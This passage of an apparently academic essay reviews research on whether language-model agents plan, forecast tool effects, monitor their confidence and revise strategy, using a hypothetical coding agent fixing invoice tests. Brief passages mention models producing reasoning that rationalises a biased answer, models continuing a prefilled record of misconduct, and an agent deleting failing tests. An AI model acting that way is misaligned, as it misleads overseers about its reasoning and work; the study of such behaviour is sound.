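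That is probably too strong. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) tested whether the rhyme information at the line break affects the rhyme that the model writes. In the largest models of three families, a simple classifier could predict the coming rhyme from the activations at the line break. They then replaced those activations with ones from a poem with a different rhyme. Gemma-3-27B ended its line with the new rhyme in up to 63 percent of runs. The replacement had almost no effect in Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, because these models took the rhyme from the last word of the first line throughout. Altering the activations at that word did change the rhyme, but so would altering the word itself, so this result alone is weak evidence of a plan. The replacement test used only five pairs of poems, though the contrast between the models was large.

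Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, set a stricter standard for planning. The model's internal representation of a later word must cause it to produce both that word and a suitable lead-up. A model that has read "The capital of Texas" may already represent "Austin", but this doesn't count as planning, because the model would produce "is" next whatever the capital was called. In contrast, "Someone who handles financial records is" continues with "an accountant", and the model needs some information about the noun to get "an" right. In Qwen-3 models, Hanna and Ameisen found features for "accountant" active before the article, and suppressing such features made "an" less likely. The model with 14 billion parameters usually used "an" where it was correct, while the two smallest always used "a".

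With rhyming couplets, the same models mostly improvised, looking back for the rhyme only near the end of the second line. Hanna and Ameisen could often make the larger models switch to a different rhyme, but the words leading up to it suited the new rhyme no better than the original words did. Planning in these models seems to grow with size and vary by task, so a failure in a 14-billion-parameter model is weak evidence about much larger ones.

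A rhyme is also easy to foresee because the model can make its plan come true by writing it, whereas the coding agent's prediction that the tests will pass has no effect on whether they do.

### What agents expect from their tools

*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) reports that training a model to predict how environments respond to actions made its predictions more accurate on tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands into a computer. Among turns in which the model's reasoning contained an explicit prediction of what the computer would do next, the predictions were correct in 69.9 percent before the training and 78.3 percent after it.

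One task concerned Postfix, a program that delivers email. The trained model predicted in its reasoning that changing the routing table alone would fail, because Postfix rejects mail for unknown recipients before it checks the routing. The model therefore turned to the recipient settings. Before the training, it had got this prediction wrong.

The Postfix case looks very much like forethought. But the higher accuracy does not by itself show that the model performs better because it predicts better, although the developers treat it as direct evidence of this. A model that had simply learned more about mail servers would both predict and act better, even if its predictions never influenced its actions. The percentages also leave out every turn in which the model acted without predicting anything.

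Acting without a forecast is most dangerous when the action can't be undone. *Imagine-then-Plan* (2026) argues that most agents lack a deep understanding of how their actions will change their surroundings, and so tend to discover mistakes only when it is too late to reverse them. The coding agent could undo its rounding edit, but if it had deleted the only copy of last year's invoices, an accurate diagnosis afterwards would not have recovered them.

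An obvious remedy is to give the agent a simulator for trying out actions. Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026), in *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, did this with nine models that can process images. Some of the tasks required action, such as crossing a frozen lake without falling in or pushing boxes into place in the puzzle game Sokoban. For these tasks, the simulator was a copy of the environment, so its forecasts were accurate.

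The models needed the simulator's help. Without it, GPT-5 succeeded in 77 percent of the frozen-lake tasks but only 6 percent of the Sokoban puzzles, where a box pushed into a corner can never be moved out. Yet with the simulator available, most models outside the GPT-5 family did worse on average in the tasks that required action. Across the whole study, some models consulted it in fewer than 1 percent of cases, and the models misused about 15 percent of the simulated results. The larger GPT models consulted it less than the smaller ones. Meta's Llama models consulted it most but gained little. Qian and colleagues argue that the main problem is the agents' judgement about when to simulate and how to use the result.

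These findings concern forecasts from a simulator, and a model that neglects the simulator may still anticipate results on its own. GPT-5 dates from August 2025, so its scores are little guide to what the newest models can do. But the results show that an agent can have access to an accurate forecast and not benefit from it.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving World Models for LLM Agent Planning*, came closer to showing that forecasts affect an agent's choices. They kept the agent and its underlying model fixed and varied only whether it received no forecasts, unreliable ones or perfect ones. They scored the agent by how often it chose the same action as a "teacher" whose choices were treated as correct. The agent scored higher with perfect forecasts than with none, and lower with unreliable ones. If it had ignored the forecasts, the three scores should have been about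 the same.

The results may differ from Qian and colleagues' because Qian's agents had to decide what to simulate, while Zhang and colleagues gave their agents the forecasts. In the full system that Zhang and colleagues later built, the agent drafts an action, a separate forecaster predicts the result, and the agent then chooses again. The agent sees the prediction only if the forecaster's confidence is high enough, because a bad forecast can be worse than no forecast.

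In both studies, though, the forecasts came from outside the agent. *WMLLM* (2026) describes an agent that must itself forecast the consequences of a proposed solution before trying it. The error in its forecast feeds into its training, which can improve later forecasts but doesn't guarantee that the agent will act on them.

### Whether the forecast drives the act

A sceptic can accept all these results and still maintain that an agent's own written forecast is only commentary, with no effect on what the agent does. A football commentator can correctly predict that a striker will go left without influencing the striker. Ma and Rui's experiment gives this objection some support. Several models carried information about the coming rhyme at the line break but made almost no use of it there. If a model can leave internal information unused, it can presumably do the same with a forecast it has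 written.

Experiments on stated reasoning provide more evidence for the sceptic. In the same 2025 research, the Anthropic team asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the sum of 36 and 59, and it correctly answered 95. One set of features had estimated the rough size of the answer while another determined that its last digit was 5. When the researchers asked how it had got the answer, the model instead described the method taught in schools, which is to add the ones, carry the 1 and add the tens.

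That explanation came after the answer, so it could not have affected it. Reasoning that comes before an answer can also mislead. Maar and colleagues cite experiments from 2023 in which models that had been biased towards a wrong answer often produced reasoning that justified it. Work from 2025 found the same problem in newer reasoning models. Maar and colleagues interpret this as a kind of planning, since a model that rationalises an answer must already have that answer when it begins to write. This should worry anyone who relies on an agent's forecasts, because a model that can produce reasoning to fit a conclusion can also produce a forecast to fit an edit it was going to make anyway.

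Written reasoning, including a forecast, can still affect what a model does next, because the model takes in its own earlier output as it continues. Zhang and colleagues' agent clearly responded to forecasts in its input. The sceptic may be right that some forecasts have no effect, but only testing a particular forecast can show whether it has one.

### Altering the coding agent's forecast

An experimenter can test the coding agent's forecast in the same way as its plan, by changing it and watching what the agent does next. In the invoice run, she would stop the model's output before the edit, just after the forecast that rounding only the total should make all three tests pass. She would replace that with a forecast that the edit will fix one test and break another, then let the model continue. This assumes that the forecast came before the edit, as the plan came before the command at the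 start of the run. A language model produces its text in order, so a forecast written after the edit can't have influenced it.

The same input can lead to different outputs, so she needs many runs. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that the agent makes the rounding edit in 95 of 100 runs with the original forecast, in 94 when she rewords the forecast without changing its meaning, and in only 30 with the pessimistic forecast. The edit is then 64 percentage points less frequent with the pessimistic forecast than with the reworded one, and the agent is clearly responding to the forecast's meaning. If the agent instead makes the edit in 93 runs with the pessimistic forecast, the sceptic has a good case.

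The good case isn't conclusive, because the pessimistic forecast clashes with the diagnosis above it that the rounding is at fault. The model might treat the clash as a mistake and ignore it. A better alteration would fit the diagnosis, such as a forecast that the edit will make all three tests pass but also change the totals on invoices customers have already paid. An agent with any forethought should hesitate before making that edit, or at least ask the programmer.

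If the agent does hesitate, then a forecast of trouble can stop it, but the forecast of success in the original run may still have contributed nothing. To find out, the experimenter has to delete the forecast and leave only the diagnosis. If the agent still makes the edit in 95 runs out of 100, it didn't need the forecast. Many human expectations work this way too. A woman crossing an empty street isn't guided at each step by the thought that she will reach the other side, but she stops if she hears a lorry. We would still credit her with forethought, and it seems fair to credit the agent with it too, provided that the agent produces the warning itself when there is something to warn about.

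The test can also miss real foresight. The model may represent the likely result internally before it writes anything, as Claude 3.5 Haiku represented "rabbit" at the line break, and the written forecast may only report that representation. Changing the forecast would then not change the action. To detect this, researchers would have to alter the internal representation, as the Anthropic team did with the rhymes. None of the experiments above did this for an agent's forecast about the effects of its tools.

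The forecast can also affect what the agent does after the tests have run. In the original run, the agent undid the edit after the results contradicted the forecast. Suppose the experimenter changed the forecast to say that the edit would repair one of the three tests, that the other two had a separate cause, and that the fourth test would fail until someone updated it. The same results would then confirm the forecast, and a sensible agent would keep the edit and look for the second fault. An agent that still undid the edit would be reacting only to the failed tests.

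Given Zhang and colleagues' results, the coding agent would probably respond to an altered forecast in at least some of these tests. The original forecast is much less likely to have been needed for the first edit, since the rounding had already been diagnosed as the cause and the repair followed from that.

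## Monitoring oneself and judging one's own abilities

In the invoice run, the coding agent made a forecast about the shop's code but none about itself, such as that it had a 60 percent chance of finding the fault without help. Judgements like that belong to self-reflectiveness, the last of Bandura's four functions. *Agency* describes people as making corrective adjustments after examining themselves, so a judgement that never affected what the agent did would be a poor example of self-reflectiveness.

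Thomas Nelson and Louis Narens published the best-known psychological model of this ability in 1990, as part of their work on memory. They divided thinking into two levels. At the *object level*, a person does the task itself, such as memorising French vocabulary. The *meta-level* contains a simplified picture of how the work is going, for example that the person knows the verbs but not the food words. *Monitoring* is the flow of information from the object level to the meta-level, which keeps the picture up to date. *Control* runs the other way, as when the person stops drilling verbs and moves on to the food words.

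Monitoring and control can fail separately. A student with poor monitoring thinks he knows the food words because he has just read them, and goes to bed. A student with poor control realises that he doesn't know them but revises the verbs again because it is more pleasant.

Three claims about self-monitoring in language models are easy to confuse. A model may *report* a confidence, such as by printing "80 percent" beside an answer. It may *act* on its confidence by declining questions it would probably get wrong. And it may have *access* to its own internal states, so that its reports are based on them. Accurate reports don't prove access. A man who has often been told that he forgets names can correctly put his chance of remembering a new one at 10 percent without any introspection.

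### Calibration

Confidence is *calibrated* if it matches how often the answers are right. When a weather forecaster gives a 70 percent chance of rain, it should rain about 70 percent of the time. The usual measure of how far a model falls short is the expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort the answers into bins of similar confidence and calculate

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

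Here N is the total number of answers, n_b is the number in bin b, accuracy_b is the share of those that are right, and confidence_b is their average stated confidence. The sum runs over all the bins. Suppose a model gives ten answers (the numbers are invented):

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Gap | Gap × share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 4 | 3 | 75% | 0.15 | 0.06 |
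| 60% | 4 | 2 | 50% | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 20% | 2 | 1 | 50% | 0.30 | 0.06 |

The last column adds up to an ECE of 0.16, so the stated confidence is off by 16 percentage points on average. Comparing only the overall averages would hide this. The model's average confidence is 64 percent and it gets 60 percent right, which looks nearly perfect, because its underconfidence in the bottom row offsets its overconfidence in the other two. (Ten answers are far too few for a real test. One lucky guess in the bottom row changes the accuracy there by 50 points.)

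A low ECE also doesn't guarantee that a model's confidence is useful. A model that put 60 percent beside all ten answers would have an ECE of zero, but nobody could use its confidence to decide which answers to check. Researchers therefore also measure *discrimination*, the ability to give right answers more confidence than wrong ones. They pair every right answer with every wrong one and calculate the fraction of pairs in which the right answer has the higher confidence, counting ties as half. This fraction is called AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. With their original confidences, the ten answers score 15 out of 24 pairs, or 0.625, compared with 0.5 for chance.

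### Predicting one's own success

Most studies of confidence measure a model's confidence in an answer it has already given. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, measured it beforehand, which is closer to what Bandura meant by a belief about one's abilities. They showed models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families 1,140 short programming tasks and asked each model to estimate its chance of solving each task in a single attempt, after warning it that failure would be very costly. The models attempted the tasks in separate runs.

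Every model overestimated its success rate, but most could distinguish tasks they could do from tasks they couldn't somewhat better than chance. Newer and larger models were not generally better at making this distinction, although successive Claude models became less overconfident and appeared to distinguish better. The test required turning off the models' step-by-step reasoning, because a reasoning model could have solved the task before estimating whether it would succeed.

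A second experiment was more like the invoice run. Ten models each tried to repair 499 faults in real software projects, with up to 70 tool calls per fault, and estimated their chance of success after every call. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, although Barkan and colleagues had expected the estimates to improve as the models got to know the code. Only GPT-4o, the weakest model tested, became much less overconfident. The Sonnet models' confidence rose quickly on tasks they eventually solved, but it also rose, more slowly, on tasks they eventually failed.

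Many people also underestimate how much work a repair still needs, but Barkan and colleagues had no human results for comparison. Faulty tests could also account for part of the measured overconfidence, since a test that rejects a correct repair makes a justified estimate look too high. The newest models in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1, date from late 2025, so current models may do better or worse.

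It is also unclear what the stated percentage measures. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) argues that it depends more on whether a model will stand by its answer than on whether the answer is right. This might explain the gradual rise in confidence during repairs that went on to fail, if the models became more committed to a repair the longer they worked on it. Nobody has tested that explanation.

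### Acting on confidence

Barkan and colleagues also measured the financial cost of overconfidence. They offered models 512 series of nine programming contracts, each paying a dollar for correct code and costing a dollar for incorrect code. Half the tasks were ones that all the models had solved, and half were ones that none had. A model that accepted every contract would therefore break even on average, as would one that declined them all, while a model that judged its own abilities perfectly would earn an average of 50 cents per contract offered.

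The models' decisions closely matched their stated chances of success. Each model accepted contracts above a rough threshold and declined those below it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet learned from its failures. By the fifth contract it was accepting about half of the contracts offered, and its profits rose. It hadn't become better at telling which contracts would succeed, so it earned more mainly by being more cautious. GPT-4.1 barely changed its behaviour and roughly broke even. All the models continued to predict success more than half the time, although their past odds had been even.

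Barkan and colleagues reasonably take the fit between estimates and decisions as a sign that the estimates are genuine. But the models had to give the percentage and then the decision in a single line, and their instructions told them to decline contracts they weren't confident about. A model that had just written "20 percent" would have contradicted itself by writing "yes", so some of the fit may come from training on text in which people don't contradict themselves within a line.

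Researchers who study animals can't ask a monkey how sure it is, so they let it skip some trials and see which ones it skips. Ackerman (2025), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, adapted this method for language models. In his Delegate Game, a model never states its confidence. It either answers a question or passes it to a teammate whose earlier results it has seen, with the goal of maximizing the team's score. Ackerman had already tested the models on the same questions, so he could see whether they gave the teammate the ones they tended to get wrong.

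Some questions look hard to anybody, and a model could pass those on without monitoring itself, so Ackerman removed the statistical effect of features such as length, topic and human ratings of difficulty. After that, the correlation between getting a question right in the earlier test and answering it rather than passing it on in the game was never above 0.3, where 1 is perfect. For some models he could use a more sensitive measure, how evenly the model had spread its probability over the possible answers, and the best correlation was then nearly 0.5. More recent models generally did better.

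The models made little use of this ability, however. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet delegated well enough for the team to beat its better member, by 5.4 points on one set of questions and 8.6 on another. Some models hardly ever delegated, even to a teammate with a perfect record. Several delegated more of the factual questions with numerical answers, although they were better than average at those. In Nelson and Narens's terms, these models may have had fairly good monitoring but poor control.

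Correlations can't show that confidence caused the choice, but interventions can. In the experiment on reported confidence, researchers found a direction in the activations of Google's Gemma 4 model that went with high or low reported confidence. They pushed the activations along it at the moment when the model had to commit to its answer or abstain. A push towards low confidence made it abstain more often. A push towards high confidence did less, plausibly because the model seldom abstained anyway. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) separates two stages in such decisions, forming a confidence and setting the threshold for acting on it, and reports causal evidence for both. (Two students can be equally unsure of an answer, and only the one who loses marks for mistakes leaves it blank.)

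This is better evidence than any we have for the coding agent's forecasts, where it remained uncertain whether the written prediction affected what the agent did. At least in these experiments, something that corresponds to confidence helps determine what the model does.

### Access to internal states

An internal state can affect a person's behaviour without their knowing it. For example, a hungry man may snap at his children and blame the noise. So evidence that confidence affects a model's choices is not by itself evidence that the model can detect its own confidence.

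In *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control*, Li, Xiong and colleagues (2025) adapted neurofeedback, a method from neuroscience, to test whether language models can monitor their own activations. In neurofeedback, someone who is afraid of spiders watches a score that tracks the fear response in her brain and tries to lower it. The researchers gave the models sentences about moral and immoral conduct, each with a label that depended on how strongly the sentence activated a chosen pattern inside the model, and then asked them to label new sentences. The models improved with more examples, and did better when the pattern corresponded to the moral quality of the sentence than when it had no obvious meaning. They always fell well short of what full access to the activations would allow. They could also, to some extent, write new sentences that produced a requested label.

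A model could do much of this without any introspection. If immoral sentences tend to get one label and moral sentences the other, it only has to read the sentences. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic raises this objection, and in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) sets four conditions for a report to count as introspective. The report must be accurate, and it must depend on the state it describes, so that a different state would have led to a different report. The model must not have worked it out by reading its own output. And the model must represent the fact that it is in the state before it reports it, which rules out a model that answers "I am thinking about love" only because something pushes it towards the word "love".

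To test this, Lindsey recorded the activations associated with a word such as "dust" or "poetry", then added them to the model's activations while it answered a question unrelated to that word. Lindsey told the model that researchers might inject a "thought" this way, and asked whether it detected one and what it was about. At the best injection strength and location, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and correctly named the concept in about 20 percent of trials. Neither it nor any other publicly released Claude model reported an injection in 100 trials without one. Lindsey counted a success only if the model reported the injection before mentioning the concept, because otherwise it could have inferred the injection from its own odd choice of words. The injections did not make the model answer "yes" more often to unrelated questions.

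In one failed trial, the model denied noticing anything after an injection of "ocean", then added, "The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." The injected concept affected the model's answer but wasn't available for it to report, as with the hungry father. Even when the models succeeded, they often described the experience in terms that Lindsey couldn't verify and suspects they made up. He also acknowledges that he has only indirect evidence for his fourth condition.

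Other researchers have found similar effects in open-weight models. *Latent Introspection* (2026) describes signs of detection in two Qwen models and a Llama model. The Llama model's accuracy fell from 75.2 percent without background information about introspection to 37.9 percent with a document in favour of it, while the same information helped the smaller Qwen model. An ability that depends this much on a document in the prompt is unreliable. Training can make detection far more reliable. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) cites an experiment by Rivera and Africa in which a specially trained model detected 95.5 percent of injections with no false alarms. But such training may install a purpose-built detector, so the result is weak evidence about what ordinary models can do.

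Critics disagree about what the detection shows. Lederman and Mahowald argue that models notice that something is unusual but can't reliably identify it, and tend to guess common words. This doesn't fit Lindsey's results very well, since he counted only trials in which Opus 4.1 named the right concept. However, as Lindsey points out, naming the concept is unsurprising, because an injected concept makes a model talk about it anyway. The model's "yes" when asked whether it detects an injected concept still needs explaining.

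*Can LLMs Introspect?* accepts that the models detect the injections but asks whether detection requires any representation of their own states. Detection may take only a sensitivity to irregularity, just as a person who hears static on the radio can know that something is wrong without thinking about her own hearing. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) gives a reason to take this possibility seriously, citing work by Singh and colleagues in which models could not reliably tell interference with their activations from a change to their input. A model that was observing its own states should be able to tell the two apart.

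Another of Lindsey's experiments suggests the opposite. He injected a word while the model read an unrelated sentence, and the model could often both name the injected word and copy out the sentence correctly. So it hadn't mistaken the injection for text. But the prompt told the model which of the two to report, and finding something one has been told to look for is easier than working out where something odd came from. The critics' case is stronger for now, because although the models have some access to some of their states, nobody has shown that they represent those states as their own.

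Lindsey also tested whether models can control their internal activations. He told them to think about aquariums while copying out an unrelated sentence. The activations for "aquariums" were stronger than when he told the models not to think about them. Activations in the second case were still usually above the baseline, much as people who try not to think of a white bear tend to think of one anyway. This is control only in a limited sense, because the models were following Lindsey's instruction rather than acting on any monitoring of their own.

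### Intended and unintended words

A room looks still when a person moves her eyes, but it seems to jump if she gently presses the side of one eye through the lid, even though the image on the retina shifts in both cases. The usual explanation is that when the brain sends a command to the eye muscles, it also predicts how the image will shift, and a shift that matches the prediction isn't perceived as movement in the world. Pressing on the eye moves it without such a command, so the brain has no matching prediction.

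The *comparator account* extends this explanation to the sense of agency, the feeling of being the one who does something. The brain predicts the sensory result of each movement and compares it with the actual result. The person feels that she made the movement if the two match, and that it happened to her if they don't. The same comparison is also a common explanation of why people can't tickle themselves.

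Lindsey ran a test that resembles a search for a comparator. He showed models a sentence and asked for the first word that came to mind, but replaced their answer with a random word, such as "bread". When he asked whether they had meant to say it, they usually answered that it was an accident. He then injected the activations for "bread" at the point where the model had been reading the sentence, before the planted word. Claude Opus 4.1 now often accepted the word as intended, and even invented a reason for it. Injecting an unrelated word, or injecting "bread" after the planted word, did not have this effect. The model seems to have checked the word against what it had been about to say.

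People can be fooled in much the same way. In 1999 Daniel Wegner and Thalia Wheatley had volunteers move a cursor together with a partner who was secretly working for the experimenters. When the partner forced the cursor to stop on a picture of a swan, volunteers who had heard the word "swan" a few seconds earlier were more inclined to think they had meant to stop there. Hearing it just afterwards had less effect. Wegner and Wheatley concluded that people partly infer that they caused an action from having had a matching thought shortly before it. So the model's check could still resemble the human one, even though Lindsey could trick it.

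The closest thing to a comparator appears in *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026), which studied the open model Llama-3.1-70B. As a model processes a text, it stores intermediate results for each word and reuses them later. The researchers found that the results stored for the user's question included the topic the model was going to write about. When they replaced these results with ones from a different question, the model reported that somebody had planted the beginning of its answer, although nobody had. When the replacement made the stored topic agree with text that the researchers had planted, the model was less likely to report the planting. Both results are what one would expect if the model compares a stored intention with the text that actually appears.

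In humans, however, the comparator account concerns the predicted *result* of a movement, such as the feeling of one's own fingers on one's ribs. The models instead compare words they were about to produce with words in the record, and those words are the act itself, not its result. For the coding agent, the equivalent of a sensory result would be the test outcome. The agent did compare that outcome with a prediction, but both were written in the record, where anyone could have compared them.

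The timing also differs. A human comparator works during the movement, whether or not anyone asks, while Llama-3.1-70B computed its comparison just before giving its verdict. Even without being asked, though, the model's next words became less predictable when the text departed from the topic it had stored. Whether any of this could amount to a *sense* of agency depends on whether monitoring requires felt experience.

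A model's denial that it wrote a text is also weak evidence of self-recognition unless the model sometimes admits to text it did write. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that several recent models, after continuing a record of serious misconduct that researchers had written for them, correctly answered that the earlier messages weren't theirs. But the models might deny any misconduct, including their own. To rule this out, the researchers would have needed misconduct that the models had actually produced, which is hard to obtain. The ability to recognize text as someone else's is also of little use to an agent that doesn't apply it. In the simulated investment fund, several models treated GPT-4o mini's bad record as their own past and continued in the same way.

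### Confidence and self-efficacy

Bandura cared about self-efficacy, people's belief in their abilities, because it affects what they do. People who think they can do something choose harder tasks, put more effort into them and keep going longer after a setback. A model's stated chance of success is a much weaker candidate for self-efficacy if it has no effect on the model's behavior, even if it is perfectly calibrated. Bandura didn't require the belief to be accurate, and thought a slight overestimate was often useful, since people who attempt only what they are sure of seldom find out what else they could do. The overconfidence that Barkan and colleagues found therefore doesn't count against self-efficacy in models.

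The best human experiments change people's beliefs about their ability without changing the ability itself. In 1979 Robert Weinberg, Daniel Gould and Allen Jackson had people compete at holding out a leg for as long as possible. They told some people that their opponent had a knee injury and others that he was a track athlete. In fact the opponent was working with the experimenters and always won. Those who thought he was injured held out longer, though their legs were presumably no stronger, and after losing the first round they tried harder in the second.

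Decent evidence suggests that a language model's confidence affects whether it chooses to attempt a task. Pushing Gemma 4 towards low confidence made it decline to answer, just as low self-efficacy makes people avoid a task. The results from the contracts and the Delegate Game also support this.

The evidence about effort is much weaker. *Boosting Self-Efficacy and Performance of Large Language Models via Verbal Efficacy Stimulations* (2025) applies Bandura's idea directly by using encouraging prompts. Encouragement also made Gemini 2.0 Flash build somewhat taller towers out of blocks. But better work after encouragement doesn't show that the model's belief about itself changed. An encouraging prompt such as "Really go for it" is also an instruction, and the model may simply be following it. To attribute the improvement to self-efficacy, a researcher would have to show that the prompt raised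 the model's estimate of its own ability and that the higher estimate increased its effort.

There is almost no evidence on whether a model's confidence affects how long it persists. Everitt and colleagues recorded whether models rebuilt a collapsed tower, but did not relate this to the models' estimates of their chances of success. Barkan and colleagues collected a confidence estimate after every tool call, which is close to the data needed, but they used it to study accuracy, not whether losing confidence made a model stop sooner.

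The leg experiment could be adapted for the coding agent. The experimenter would give the agent a fault that it can't repair with its tools, so that runs could differ only in when it gave up. In half the runs, the record would show that the agent had fixed nine of the last ten faults in the shop's code, and in the other half only two. She would ask the agent to estimate its chance of success at the start, then count how many different explanations of the fault it tried before handing the job back to the programmer. How well it chose the next explanation belongs under changing strategy after failure.

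If the agent with the good record tried more explanations, that might only be because it had concluded that the shop's code was easy to repair. The experimenter could check this by attributing the same records to an unrelated agent. If the records had just as much effect, the agent was judging the code, but if they had much less, its persistence depended on its self-efficacy. The scaffold must not cut either run short, because an agent that stops after twenty steps as instructed hasn't given up.

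## Changing strategy after failure

The coding agent's first repair fixed one invoice test and broke another, so it undid the edit and began comparing orders. In a person this would be self-reactiveness. *Social Cognitive Theory of Self-Regulation* (Bandura, 1991) divides this into three steps: observing one's own conduct, judging it against a standard, and reacting to that judgement.

He illustrates this with successful novelists, who have no supervisor and so often allow themselves other activities only after writing a set amount. Suppose a novelist wants to write 1,000 words a day. At lunchtime she counts 600, decides this is too few, and puts off her swim until she has written the rest.

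Each step can fail. If she counts only at the end of the month, she learns about a bad first week too late to act on it. If she blames the shortfall on a power cut, she has no reason to change her habits, because people criticise themselves only for failures they feel responsible for. She can also observe herself accurately and still not react. Bandura and Daniel Cervone told people how well they were doing at a strenuous task. Those who set themselves no goal did not try harder, while those who set out to beat their earlier performance improved the most.

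The coding agent had ideal conditions for the first two steps, since the tests gave a clear result right after each edit. It reacted by changing the code and showed no sign of anything like the smoker's disgust. The lack of disgust may not have mattered for the repair because, according to Bandura, strong dissatisfaction with oneself can interfere with thinking up and testing alternatives on complicated tasks.

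### The control loop

Carver and Scheier (1998), in *On the Self-Regulation of Behavior*, describe a simpler mechanism in which feedback regulates behaviour. A person perceives the current state of things, compares it with a *reference value*, the state she is trying to bring about, and acts to reduce any gap. Outside disturbances can open the gap again.

Let the novelist's reference value be 1,000 words a day, and suppose that she adds an hour of work for every 200 words she falls short (the numbers are invented):

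| Day | Words per hour | Hours | Words written | Gap | Change for the next day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 200 | 3 | 600 | 400 | 2 hours more |
| Tuesday | 200 | 5 | 1,000 | 0 | none |
| Wednesday | 160 | 5 | 800 | 200 | 1 hour more |
| Thursday | 160 | 6 | 960 | 40 | 12 minutes more |

On Wednesday her son is home with a cold, and she writes more slowly. By Thursday she is nearly back to 1,000 words, although her rule includes nothing about colds or children. Feedback loops are appealing because they can correct for a disturbance without identifying it.

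Bandura's objection applies to Tuesday, when the gap is zero and the loop changes nothing. If she had written 1,200 words, the same rule would have taken an hour off her next day. Bandura argued that people who reach a standard and feel sure of their abilities generally set a higher one, and that a system which only closed gaps would produce "circular action that leads nowhere." People also work harder as soon as they adopt a goal, before they get any feedback. *Negative self-efficacy and goal effects revisited* (Bandura and Locke, 2003) describes two processes that work together, in which people create discrepancies by taking on challenging goals and then reduce them.

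There is some evidence that people set goals above their past performance without being pushed. In *Prevalence and prediction of positive discrepancy creation*, participants chose how many problems to do on each of four intellectual tasks, and setting such goals was "not uncommon", even after a lot of practice. But Schmidt (2012), in *The Setting of Personal Goals as a Bayesian Calibration Process*, notes that people also often revise a goal to bring it closer to what they are achieving.

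Control theorists thought the objection misrepresented them. Klein disputed the claim that their theory deals only with reducing discrepancies. The theory can include rising standards by putting a second loop above the first. If the novelist wants to finish her book by June and is behind, the higher loop raises her daily reference value from 1,000 words to 1,200. Vancouver, in *Response to Bandura*, points out that both theories arrange goals in a hierarchy of this kind. Bandura had accepted in 1991 that a system for changing standards could sit on top of a feedback loop, provided it also anticipated the effort needed, assessed its own abilities, questioned its standards and reacted emotionally to its own performance.

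The dispute about structure is therefore smaller than the tone of the exchange suggests. But a weakness of the stacked loops is that they explain why 1,200 replaced 1,000 only by appealing to the June deadline, which itself needs explaining.

The two sides also disagree about awareness. Locke's *Goal Theory vs. Control Theory* matches the parts of a mechanical loop with human counterparts, which include being aware of a discrepancy and wanting to reduce it. Vancouver replies that control theory doesn't predict that people will perceive their discrepancies, since much of the loop operates subconsciously. If he is right, a program's lack of awareness wouldn't stop it from regulating itself in the control theorists' sense.

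### Raising the standard

The coding agent stopped when all forty tests passed, which is the inertness Bandura complained about. It could have created a discrepancy of its own by noticing that no test covered an order with two discount codes, writing a test for that case, and repairing the code until the new test passed. A coding agent might well do this, but if its standing instructions told it to extend the tests after every repair, the scaffold's author, not the agent, would have raised the standard.

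The o3 agent that Szeider left without a task comes closer, since its project became more ambitious. But it never set itself a higher standard after meeting a definite one, and its system prompt included an instruction to keep exploring.

The four-task experiment would be easy to repeat with language-model agents. The experimenter would let the agent decide how many problems to attempt, tell it its score after each round, and ask it to set a target for the next. Rising targets wouldn't prove much by themselves, because the agent could be imitating the many promises to do better next time in human writing. The experimenter should therefore secretly lower some of the targets in the record. If the agent then attempts fewer problems, the target was affecting its work.

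### Four depths of revision

After an action fails, an agent can revise its strategy a little or a lot. The smallest response is to *retry* the same action, which may work if a network connection dropped but won't help if the code is wrong. The agent can also *change its method* while keeping the subgoal. For example, if it still thought rounding was the cause, it could try rounding to more decimal places. It can *change the subgoal* by dropping the rounding and looking for what the failing orders have in common. Or it can *change the standard* by settling for thirty-nine tests out of forty or concluding that one of the tests contains a wrong answer.

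The coding agent changed its subgoal when it dropped the diagnosis along with the edit, but it kept the tests as its standard. Changing the standard too wouldn't necessarily have been better. An agent that deletes the failing tests changes its standard, as does a smoker who decides on Wednesday that two a day is fine. Whether such a change is justified depends on the reason for it. A programmer who finds that a test was written for last year's tax rate is right to change it.

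A change of approach also doesn't prove that the agent used information from its failure. Outputs vary, so a second attempt will often differ from the first even if the first had no influence on it. The coding agent's choice does look informed, because its rounding edit had fixed one of three tests and comparing orders is a good way to find out how the other two differ.

To check, an experimenter could stop the run after the failed repair and continue it many times under three conditions: the agent sees the full test results, sees only a message that the repair failed, or starts again with no trace of the failure. Suppose (again with invented numbers) that it finds the discount fault within two edits in 70, 45 and 40 percent of runs, respectively. Then the information about the fault in the test results adds 25 points, and knowing only that the rounding repair failed adds 5. If all three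 figures were around 40, the agent would just be guessing again, without using what happened in the failed repair.

### When something else finds the mistake

The hardest part of correcting a mistake is discovering that there is one, and a failed test does this for the agent. Much of the early enthusiasm about self-correction came from experiments that gave agents this kind of help. In Reflexion, a method that Noah Shinn and colleagues published in 2023, an agent attempts a task, receives a signal of success or failure, and writes a short comment on what went wrong. The scaffold then adds the comment to the input for the next attempt. One such agent eventually completed 130 of 134 simulated household tasks. But the scaffold detected the failures that this agent diagnosed, using a rule that triggered reflection when the agent kept repeating an action with the same result or took more than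 thirty actions in one attempt.

The Reflexion agent wrote its own tests for programming problems. This worked well on one well-known set of problems. On another, incorrect programs too often passed the tests, and the agent did slightly worse than the same model without Reflexion.

Later in 2023, Jie Huang and colleagues pointed out in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* that some earlier studies had used the correct answers to decide when a model should stop revising. A model can then raise its score just by guessing again whenever it is wrong. Without that help, the models Huang's team tested generally became less accurate after reviewing their own reasoning, because they changed more right answers to wrong ones than wrong answers to right ones.

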